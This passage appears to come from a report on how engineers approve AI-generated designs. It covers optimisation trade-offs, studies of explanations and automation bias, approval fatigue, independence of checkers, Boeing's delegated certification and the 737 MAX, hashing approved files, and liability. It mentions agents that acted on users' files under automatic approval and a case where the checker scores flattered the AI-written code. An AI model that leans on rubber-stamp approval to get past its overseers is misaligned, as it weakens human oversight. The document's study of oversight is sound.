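The choice between them depends on how well anyone knows the real force, whether the 180 MPa limit already includes a safety allowance, what happens if the pump comes loose, and how much the added mass matters. Choosing C over A adds only 35 g, but doing the same for 2,000 similar parts would add 69 kg to the aircraft.

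The three designs are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative improves on one aim without doing worse on another. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that such designs are mathematically equally good, but the person deciding usually prefers some to others.

A common shortcut is to give each aim a weight and add up the weighted scores. Ceyhan (2026) explains in *ParetoChat* that people find these weights hard to set, partly because the aims have different units, and that a weighted sum generally misses some of the efficient designs. Design B is one of these. Going from A to B adds 17 g and raises the ratio by 0.39, while going from B to C adds another 17 g and raises it by 0.45. If the weights make a gain of 0.39 worth an extra 17 g, they also make a gain of 0.45 worth it, so C scores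 higher than B. If they don't, B scores no higher than A. No fixed weights therefore make B the sole winner, even though it is the obvious choice for an engineer with a limit of 125 g.

Interactive optimisation brings the engineer into the search:

1. The engineer sets the constraints that every design must meet, such as the force, its direction and the stress limit.
2. The software finds a range of efficient designs, and the engineer inspects them.
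3. The engineer asks for a change. In *reference-point methods*, this means naming target values, such as 120 g and a ratio of 1.5, and the software looks for efficient designs near them. In a method called NIMBUS, the engineer marks each aim as one to improve, keep as it is or allow to get worse.
4. The software calculates new designs, and the engineer repeats the process until one is worth choosing.

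Engineers can also influence a shape directly. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the user inspects a preliminary structure, marks regions of concern and changes the required feature size there.

Ceyhan's system uses a language model to turn requests in ordinary language into settings for the optimiser. In Ceyhan's tests, which used simulated users and past delivery data from Just Eat Takeaway, the model sometimes translated a preference wrongly. "A bit stronger" could mean a ratio of 1.2 or 2, so the engineer should see the setting and be able to correct it.

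In interactive optimisation, an engineer who can change anything can loosen a safety limit until a favourite design passes. The engineer should therefore fix the constraints before the search starts and adjust only preferences during it, much as Tan fixed the spar's criteria before the run.

Optimisers also tend to remove slack that nobody listed as an aim. In an example from Bellenguez and colleagues, a delivery route planned by hand often leaves the driver some spare time, but an algorithm that minimises distance can remove it, along with a sensible place to stop for lunch. A bracket designed by hand may likewise have spare strength that nobody asked for. An approver who is used to that strength has to request it when an optimiser designs the part.

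### Numbers, pictures and long shortlists

How a tool presents the alternatives affects which one people choose. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to choose among AI-generated drones, shown as pictures, as performance figures or as both. The students chose the top-scoring drone most often when they saw only the figures. In one problem with two drones, 155 students picked the odd-looking one from the figures alone, and 55 of them switched to the conventional one when they also saw the pictures.

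The students may have had good reasons. The score gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost, so it in effect counted lift twice. It also didn't measure steadiness in a cross-wind, which one of the tasks required. A student who distrusted a lopsided drone could have been using information that the score left out.

The students did worse with eight or 16 options than with two. This is weak evidence against long lists, because a guess between two drones is right half the time and the three problems had different requirements. Xu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of options on screen and showing numbers before pictures. For the bracket, a picture of the loads and supports should still come early.

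### A checker that the developer controls

*Generation and Verification*, published in October 2026, also reports a pilot of the coding assistant at the automotive company AUMOVIO. Nine developers used it for two weeks on their own production projects. The assistant had separate tools for generating code, editing it and verifying it against a set of rules. The AI could start a check, and the developer could also start one at any time, on any code.

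Developers could name more than one tool when surveyed about which they used most. The verifier got four of the ten choices, and the other two tools got three each. The pilot kept no log of actual use. The developers also ran the verifier on code that people had written, so they evidently found it useful for more than catching the AI's mistakes. They did not fully trust the assistant's code. Of the nine developers, one reported that it always followed the rules, and five reported that it did so most of the time.

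The paper warns against taking the checkers' scores at face value. By those scores, AI seems to have written safer C code than AUMOVIO's engineers, since the best AI-generated code broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per function and the company's production code broke 2.45.

The AI added defensive checks to its functions, such as confirming that a piece of data existed before using it. Engineers often left out such a check because another part of the program already guaranteed the result. The coding-rule checkers counted the missing check as a violation because they looked for patterns in the text of a single function. The extra checks take up memory and make the program's timing harder to analyse, which matters in a car. In C++ code, where the rules put more weight on the company's own conventions, the engineers broke the fewest coding rules, 0.84 per function against 1.25 for the best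 AI.

The models were given the full rules in advance and then scored against those same rules. Nobody tested whether the generated functions worked. A checker like this is still a good quick filter, but an approver who sees few violations should ask what the checker looks for and whether the generator had been given the same rules.

### When explanations help

Earlier experiments mostly failed to show that explanations help people catch wrong answers, although an approver should be able to recognize a bad answer by the bad reason given for it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments and reports that explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. One meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. In the carbohydrate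 experiment, the workers who did worst when the AI was wrong had been shown an explanation.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, but sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation also led people to rely less on wrong answers in particular.

Newer results are similar. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people overruled wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Overall accuracy improved only because the AI was usually right.

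Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This made them accept more correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrule less wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). They took agreement between the two assessments as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no guide to this, and they made no use of disagreement. At these rates, the display would lead people to accept about 37 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones in every 1,000 cases. That may be acceptable for a car buyer, but an approver should not let through 15 more bad designs to avoid 37 needless queries.

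Showing the evidence beside the answer seems to work better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim, with two source documents on the same screen. Explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. But only 55% to 57% of people with a written explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Some participants did find errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

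Expertise may not protect people from a persuasive argument. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed wrong AI labels less often than lay participants (66% compared with 76%), but had no significant advantage when the AI gave written reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people judged explanations by surface signals such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer.

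None of these participants was approving an engineering design, but the results still support a tool that shows the approver the requirement, the load arrow and the data sheet, and keeps its argument for the design short.

### Three months of reviewing an AI's work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI assistant for a statistics course. They found the reviewing repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

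In the ninth week the researchers introduced a new interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. The researchers changed the assistant's behaviour once in response to the tutors' comments, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study recorded their experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught. The filter would be risky in engineering because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, whereas someone has to read the dull drawings too, such as those of a footbridge.

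The tutors' doubts are more relevant to an approver. Someone who never learns what happened to an objection has less reason to write another, so the tool should show the correction that followed. The tutors also gave inconsistent feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but cannot supply one. Likewise, a display cannot determine how much spare strength a bracket should have.

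### Features that displace judgement

**Bulk approval** lets someone release 120 drawings with one click. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that work on people's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The reports do not show how often automatic approval causes no trouble. Users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, so adding more prompts would not solve the problem. Another 31 reports involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do. Similarly, an engineer who sees "Apply optimisation result?" cannot tell from the prompt that the arm is about to shrink from 12 mm to 3.5 mm.

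A design tool that remembers approvals and applies them to later decisions turns a habit into a rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, and they recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. An engineer who refuses a bracket with a 12 mm arm may want a thicker arm or a completely different bracket, and the tool should ask which.

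Approving actions by rules written in advance is not a simple solution. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the users wrote themselves stopped fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or having a model review the actions. People had explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions.

**Acceptance by default** releases a design if nobody objects within, say, two days. Direct evidence from engineering is lacking, but in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took extra work. Under this rule, only objecting takes work.

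**Unexplained confidence scores** can persuade people even when they carry no information. Warren and colleagues designed a study in which the AI was no more likely to be right when its confidence score was high than when it was low. People still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when the score was high and 47% when it was low. An approver who sees "94% confident" beside a bracket should be able to find out what the number measures. For example, the tool could show that engineers accepted without changes 188 of the last 200 brackets with this score, which the approver could at least check.

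Some tools let the approver do more than say yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change the parameters or add information before the agent continues. In the bracket example, the approver could turn the force sideways and run the analysis again.

A tool can also monitor whether approval is becoming automatic. Yu and colleagues found that as code reviewers gained experience with AI agents, the share of their reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The researchers recommend flagging long runs of approvals by one person for a second inspection.

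## Signing, refusing and approving again after a change

After reviewing a design, an approver can release it, release it with conditions or refuse it. An engineer who joins the company five years later should be able to find out what the approver decided and why.

### What the signature covers

The approver signs the drawing of the pump bracket to accept the evidence for one revision, and the signature does not apply to the next revision.

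Any narrower limits on an approval have to be in writing. At the Hyatt, Gillum's unqualified seal made him answerable for connections he thought another firm had designed. An approver who leaves something out should name it and the person covering it.

When someone accepts an AI's draft, Tan requires the record to identify that person and their authority, the act of acceptance, everything the AI contributed, the reasons and the evidence consulted. A company with no working process for this may not use the AI's draft at all under Tan's framework, and people do the step as they did before. For the bracket, a record might look like this (the details are invented):

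| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Pump bracket, drawing PB-114, revision B |
| Scope | Arm, base plate and bolts. Excludes the threaded inserts in the aircraft frame, which R. Osei approved on drawing FR-020 for a pull of up to 1,700 N each |
| Requirement | PB-R7, version 3: 2,000 N sideways on an 80 mm arm, stress below 180 MPa |
| Tools | Design agent 4.1 with settings file 12; stress solver 9.2 |
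| Inputs | Load file, material data sheet (issue 5), frame drawing; fingerprints attached |
| Made by AI | Shape and all dimensions; first draft of the stress report |
| Checks done | L. Brandt confirmed the load direction against PB-R7 and calculated 167 MPa by hand. A program measured all 60 dimensions |
| Open points | Vibration test due in March, owner L. Brandt. No bracket may fly before it passes |
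| Reasons | The stress is only 7% below the limit. Accepted because the workshop will hold the thickness to ±0.2 mm, which keeps the stress below 173 MPa |
| Decision | Released for manufacture, not for flight |
| Approver | J. Hartley, authorised for structural parts until December 2027; signature and date |

The reasons for an approval are the hardest part to reconstruct later. "All criteria met" would add nothing, because the tool's report already lists the criteria. The entry in the table shows a later engineer that the approval depends on a tight tolerance. If the company moves the work to a cheaper machine that holds only ±0.5 mm, some arms could exceed the stress limit, so somebody has to review the design again.

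A refusal needs the same record as an approval, plus a note of what would change the approver's mind. This record should stay attached to the design. Otherwise a project manager can take the design to a second approver who doesn't know about the refusal.

### Records and disclosure of AI use

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has guidelines that call for records of the inputs, outputs and validation, and of how the engineer processed the data and assessed the tool. Only data that a licensed engineer has verified should go into the tool, and nobody should change that data without the engineer's knowledge. A colleague who corrects a number in the load file without telling the engineer goes against this guidance, even if the new number is right.

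The same guidelines do not mention telling clients about AI, and other authorities disagree on whether engineers must do so. A company that already fills in the "Made by AI" row can send that row to the client, so it has little reason to follow the more lenient authorities.

### Separating the checker from the designer

Several industries have rules about who may check a design. The rules differ mostly in how independent the checker must be of the person who produced it.

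| Rule | Who may check |
|---|---|
| US nuclear plants (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) | Anyone competent who did not do the original design, including a colleague in the same organisation |
| European aircraft design (Part 21) | A verification engineer who did not produce the compliance document |
| Cars, ISO 26262 level I1 | A different person from the author |
| Cars, level I2 | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
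| Cars, level I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release |

ISO 26262 also has a level I0, at which it recommends the check but does not require it. For the most dangerous class of functions, the overall safety assessment needs level I3.

A colleague at the next desk satisfies the first three rows and may be very good at finding errors, but refusing is harder for them because the manager who wants the design released on schedule may also decide their pay. Levels I2 and I3 help with this. The US nuclear rules address it separately by requiring quality assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

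All of these rules are about people, so two engineers who put the same question to the same AI agent could follow every rule in the table and still both repeat the agent's mistake. A company should therefore add its own rule that the checker must work from the requirement and use a different method.

### Company employees who approve for the regulator

In the United States, some aircraft engineers approve their own employer's designs on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. The arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing has had one since 2009. An expert panel described it in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing's ODA unit had more than 1,000 members, who approved designs, witnessed tests and inspected aircraft. While doing this work, they represent the FAA and are legally distinct from Boeing.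 The company must give them enough authority and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference.

In Europe, an aircraft design company needs an independent function that checks its demonstrations of compliance, but the engineers who do the checking act for the company. The regulator then chooses which items it will examine itself.

Supporters of delegation argue that the company's engineers know the aircraft far better than a regulator could, and that the FAA would otherwise need many more specialists. Critics object that a unit member who refuses a design delays a product that pays their salary. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented test of whether rules about independence can overcome this conflict of interest.

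### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to have the 737 MAX approved as an amended version of the existing 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS played a critical part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

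According to a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the paper Boeing gave the FAA on differences from the previous model listed 201 significant changes and mentioned MCAS only briefly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the outcome "catastrophic", but Boeing did not give the FAA this result. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present the changes as small, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably.

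AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that in some instances one of Boeing's own FAA representatives raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that the design did not change adequately.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, which means some of the people who signed lacked evidence they needed. The report also found that the structure of the ODA did not ensure adequate independence.

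Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the approval, and more than 520 responded. The committee reports that 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of those had perceived it more than once. They mentioned workload, the schedule and their dual role, since the same person could be both Boeing's expert on a system and the FAA's representative for it.

According to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, 29% of respondents worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. Business Insider adds that more than 80% were confident that they could address concerns about it. Both can be true, because people may know how to complain and still expect to suffer for it. The survey measured perceptions across Boeing's ODA, so it does not show that pressure changed any particular decision about the MAX. But when two in five of its approvers report pressure,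 a company can no longer assume that those who sign felt free to refuse.

### Protecting the power to refuse

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires the FAA to approve new unit members individually and bars supervisors from interfering with their work. In 2021 the FAA also fined Boeing $1.2 million over undue pressure and the way it had organised the unit, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). The fine was only slightly more than the payment Boeing had promised Southwest for a single aircraft.

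Boeing moved the management of its ODA away from the design engineers in 2021 and set up an ombudsperson programme for unit members the following year. The Act also created the expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. In its FAA report of February 2024, the panel judged the new structure better but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. It gave several examples of how this could happen:

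- An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.
- Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones.
- Some unit members described unrequested changes to their assignments after raising concerns.
- FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

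The last example shows that approvers may need protection from managers at the regulator as well as at their employer. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms worked, and Boeing supplied none.

In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that in a later survey commissioned by Boeing, 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern, apparently about retaliation, and that the number of concerns seemed to be falling. The questions may have differed from those in the 2016 survey, so the two surveys are not a reliable measure of progress.

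The FAA renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years from June 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House* (2025) lists safeguards against interference among the criteria for the renewal. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites continued reports of undue pressure and the inspector general's advice that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning any delegated work to Boeing.

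In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX and 787. FAA (2026) explains that the agency and Boeing had been issuing certificates in alternate weeks, and that their findings on production quality were comparable over eight months. This was a sensible test of certifying individual finished aircraft, but it did not measure whether an engineer could safely refuse a design. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) and OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) report that the FAA approved two more versions of the MAX, in August and October.

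Any company can apply the panel's findings to its own approvers. Someone outside the project should set the approver's pay and assignments, and a refusal should go to a named senior engineer with no stake in the delivery date. The company should also check what happened to approvers in the two years after a refusal. If their pay fell behind or their assignments got worse, other approvers will have noticed.

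### When to approve again

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Approving a product one change at a time is efficient, but people may lose sight of how the changes interact. The inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology in old designs, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026. US nuclear rules are stricter in one respect, because they require controls on a design change comparable to those on the original design. The organisation that did the original design must also approve the change, unless the plant's operator names another.

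Automated tools make such rules more important, because regenerating a part takes so little effort that nobody may think of it as a design change. The following rules would cover the common cases:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The requirement | Re-examine every part and every gate that depends on it, including parts whose drawings stay the same |
| An input, such as a load or a material property | Recalculate everything that uses it, then approve the results again |
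| The tool's version | Leave released designs alone unless the update fixes a fault that could have affected them. Before new work, repeat whatever evidence depended on the old version |
| The output, regenerated from the same inputs and version | If the new file is identical, the approval stands. If it differs at all, treat it as a new revision |
| The approver's authority has expired | Earlier approvals stand, but new ones wait for someone with authority |

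Some evidence depends more on the tool's version than other evidence does. When the AI changes, a statistical gate needs recalibrating, while a deterministic gate only has to check the new output.

### One changed number

Suppose the pump's manufacturer revises its figures, and the sideways force on the bracket rises from 2,000 to 2,300 newtons. After the lead engineer approves the new requirement, a designer changes one line in the load file. The stress in the 12 mm arm would now be 192 MPa, above the limit. The agent starts afresh and returns a complete new bracket with a 13 mm arm, in which the stress is

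σ = 6 × 2,300 × 80 / (40 × 13²) = 163 MPa

The new bracket passes. A program then compares all 60 of its dimensions with those of the approved version and finds two differences. The arm is thicker, as expected, but the rounded corner where the arm meets the base plate has also shrunk from a radius of 5 mm to 2 mm, which nobody asked for. A sharper corner concentrates stress and makes fatigue cracks more likely, and the formula above does not account for this.

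The comparison misses a worse problem. Bolts hold the base plate to threaded inserts in the aircraft frame. The sideways force tries to tip the plate over one edge, which pulls on the two bolts 50 mm from that edge. The pull on each is

T = FL / (2d) = 2,300 × 80 / (2 × 50) = 1,840 N

where d is the distance from the edge. Before the change it was 1,600 N, and the inserts may carry only 1,700 N each. The bolts are the same and so is the frame drawing, so no comparison of files would reveal the overload. The change at the Hyatt caused the same kind of overload.

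A partial review is reasonable if the reviewer can explain, for each check they skip, why the change cannot affect its result. For the bracket, the hours might be:

| Check | Full review | Partial review | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two versions | – | 0.5 | Shows which dimensions changed |
| Force and direction against the requirement | 0.5 | 0.5 | The force changed |
| Stress in the arm | 1 | 1 | Depends on the force |
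| Corner radius and fatigue | 3 | 3 | The force and the corner both changed |
| Bolts and frame inserts | 1 | 1 | Depends on the force |
| Material supply and corrosion protection | 1.5 | 0 | Unchanged, and independent of the force |
| Fit with the pump and nearby parts | 3 | 0.5 | Only the extra 1 mm of arm matters |
| **Total hours** | **10** | **6.5** | |

The partial review saves three and a half hours, but a full review would give the company a second chance to find errors in the original. For one small bracket, the full review is probably the better choice. Either way, the reviewer has to contact R. Osei, who approved the inserts for a smaller load, and the scope row of the approval record makes that easy.

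A partial review saves more time for software. Suppose an engineer lowers the temperature at which a 6,000-line control program shuts the pump down. A code generator with fixed behaviour rewrites the whole program, and a comparison shows that one line differs. Reading the whole program at 200 lines an hour would take 30 hours. Reviewing that line and every part of the program that uses the value, then rerunning all the tests, could perhaps be done in an afternoon.

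If an AI agent rewrote the same program from scratch, 2,500 lines might differ and the other 3,500 would interact with new code, so a full review would be hard to avoid. It is better for the agent to edit the approved program and for a gate to reject any change outside the lines the engineer named.

How much a reviewer can skip also depends on how the change is described. The expert panel found that Boeing had revised its main safety management manual with only the words "Major Rewrite" as explanation, and had not marked the changes in the text. A reader of such a document has to reread all of it. The bracket's reviewer would have to do the same if the change were described only as "Regenerated for new load".

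### Proving which version was approved

An approval applies to particular files, so the workshop needs to check that it has the same ones. It can do this by comparing file fingerprints, also called cryptographic hashes, which a program calculates from the contents of each file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is a string of 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single 12 to a 13 gives a completely different one. No one knows of a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

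For the bracket, the procedure would be:

1. When the approver is ready to sign, a program calculates the fingerprints of the drawing, the requirement and the input files, and enters them in the approval record.
2. The approver signs the whole record digitally, so that nobody can replace a file and its fingerprint without invalidating the signature.
3. Before cutting any metal, the workshop calculates the fingerprint of the drawing it received and compares it with the record.
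4. If the two differ, work stops until someone finds out why.

Some mismatches will be harmless. Resaving a drawing can change its fingerprint even if the shape stays the same, because many programs store the date in the file. The company should lock the files once they are approved.

Fingerprints also help answer later questions. Yu and colleagues kept them in the audit trail for their wind-turbine foundation, which let the team trace each of the certifier's questions to the calculation it concerned.

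A matching fingerprint shows that the workshop had the right drawing, but someone still has to measure the finished arm. Software also needs an extra step, because engineers review the source code while the machine runs a program built from it. The company should record the fingerprints of both, then have a second person rebuild the program from the approved source with the same build tools and settings. If the build process is repeatable, the two programs will have the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints differ, the company cannot yet show that the program in the machine came from the approved code.

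## Liability and blame when an approved design fails

If the pump bracket cracks after two years in service and the loose pump injures an airline mechanic, the approval record shows who signed for the bracket, but not who must compensate the mechanic, who loses a licence or whether anyone has committed a crime. These questions fall under separate branches of law, and an approver can be at fault under one but not another.

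### Four kinds of liability

The details vary between countries, but the main divisions are similar:

| | What someone has to show | Approver | Employer | Tool maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | A licence holder broke the profession's rules | Yes | Only if the firm also needs a licence or certificate | No, unless it offers engineering services |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused harm | Yes, though the employer usually pays | Yes, for its own carelessness and its employees' | Possibly |
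| Product liability | A defective product caused harm | Not normally, as an employee | Yes, if it makes the product | Possibly |
| Criminal law | Serious fault, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, but rarely | In some countries | In principle |

A licensing board protects the public from unfit engineers, so it can act even when nobody has been hurt. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The injured person usually sues the employer, which is liable for its staff's careless work and has more money than they do.

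Product liability depends on the product being defective, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if all its staff were careful. To convict someone of a serious crime such as manslaughter, prosecutors generally have to prove much worse conduct than an ordinary mistake, for example ignoring an obvious risk of death. Some countries, including the UK, can also convict companies of manslaughter.

### What counts as careful enough

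In negligence, the *standard of care* is the skill and care that competent engineers in the same field would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An engineer who meets this standard is not negligent, even if a beam they designed fails. Courts usually rely on other engineers to testify about normal practice, and a licensing board's advice on AI could also serve as evidence of it, even where the advice is not binding.

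Normal practice with AI agents is still forming. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering firms, interviewed 21 leaders for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They came from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultancies, licensing bodies, and the insurance and legal professions. The institute chose them for their variety and warns that agreement among them does not measure opinion across the industry.

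All six groups held that the firm and its licensed engineers remain responsible when they use AI. This is probably a fair account of the law, though the technology vendors stand to benefit from it. The legal and insurance professionals added that an AI's mistake creates liability only when a firm relies on it without proper review. That is broadly true of negligence, but under product liability a thorough review does not excuse a defective product.

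Participants from licensing bodies expected engineers to stay involved throughout the work, which is closer to NSPE's position than to California's. Several participants thought that AI would raise expectations for record-keeping, and that a firm should be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed its output, and which assumptions they accepted or rejected. Participants generally saw no need to record every exchange with the AI.

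The standard of care could also rise as the tools improve. The ACEC Research Institute warns that firms may eventually have to explain why they did not use AI to review a design. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, similarly suggest that once a technology is demonstrably better than most people at a task, it may become unethical or illegal not to use it. For example, if most competent firms used an AI checker that reliably found loads pointing the wrong way, an engineer who relied on a manual check alone might fall below the standard, even if that check would have been good enough five years earlier.

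### Disclaimers and insurance

According to Kassabian and Lim, the terms that users click to accept disclaim all of the software vendor's liability for the software's output and leave the user to verify it. The engineer's firm remains responsible for errors in documents the engineer has stamped. If the firm compensates the mechanic, these terms may prevent it from recovering the money from the vendor, although courts in some countries refuse to enforce unreasonable terms.

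The mechanic never accepted the terms, so the terms should not bar the mechanic's own claim. But the mechanic would still need legal grounds to sue the vendor, and the vendor could argue that it expected a qualified engineer to check the design.

A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, such as prompt notice of known faults and compensation when the software does not do what its manual says. A couple of participants told the ACEC Research Institute that some infrastructure owners' contracts now include clauses on acceptable uses of AI, confidentiality, disclosure or approval.

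Such clauses can affect a firm's professional liability insurance, which generally covers negligence but often excludes promises that go beyond the ordinary standard of care. A firm that guarantees error-free AI output may therefore have to pay for an error itself. The institute's chapter on liability says little about insurance beyond advising firms to reassess their cover periodically as they use more AI. It would be sensible for a firm to ask its insurer about cover in writing before using an agent on real projects. Although no policy can restore a lost licence, an approver should also find out whether the firm's policy covers employees personally, including after they leave.

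### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability law with a directive that will apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

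The directive does not mention tools that engineers use only during design. Its effect on a vendor seems to depend on what the vendor supplied:

| Supplied by the vendor | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A program or code library that goes into the finished product | A component, so its maker can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer |
| A file that drives a machine tool or 3D printer | A product in its own right |
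| A written report or source code | Information, which is not a product |
| The design tool itself | A product, but not a component of the bracket |

The last row is the most uncertain. The mechanic would have to show that the tool itself was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the public may expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor could reply that its tool was meant for engineers who check the results. But under the directive, courts consider foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration by someone operating a machine, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Given the evidence on automation bias, a claimant could argue that a vendor should expect engineers to miss some of its tool's errors. Settling this will probably take a court case.

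The law is much clearer about the company that makes the product. That company counts as a manufacturer even if it had someone else design the product, and another party's mistake does not reduce what it owes the mechanic. If several companies are liable, the mechanic can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company may then seek a share from the others. No contract can limit liability towards an injured person.

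The mechanic normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the European Parliament and Council made this easier in complex cases:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the mechanic may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.
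- The company can rebut either presumption, and a good approval record would help it do so.

The directive also leaves large gaps for safety-critical systems. It covers injuries and damage to private property, but not damage to an airline's aircraft. It excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. A bridge does not count as a product because it is immovable, although its steel parts and software do. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but aircraft often fly for much longer. Negligence claims under national law remain available and have their own time limits.

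### Does the AI Act require oversight of design tools?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, and Irish law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists human oversight among them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. It can be a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself. It can also be a system for one of the listed purposes, which include some in critical infrastructure.

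An AI agent that designs a bracket and is used only in the engineering office probably falls outside both. It is not a component of the aircraft, and the infrastructure entry covers managing and operating services such as the electricity supply. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's own definition of "safety component" counts, so a wider definition in another product law probably would not bring a company within scope. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

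If an engineer uses the agent to design a controller that contains AI, the controller could be high-risk even though the agent is not. Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the duties for the listed purposes from August 2026 to December 2027. For most design tools, the duty to have a person approve the result will still come from licensing law, industry rules and company procedures.

### Blame without control

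The law may be unfair even where it is clear. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. In her analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. An approver is an obvious candidate because their signature is easy to find, while the reasons for the tool's error may be hard to find.

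The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame either of them. He called this a "responsibility gap". When there is such a gap, people who want someone to blame may choose whoever approved the design.

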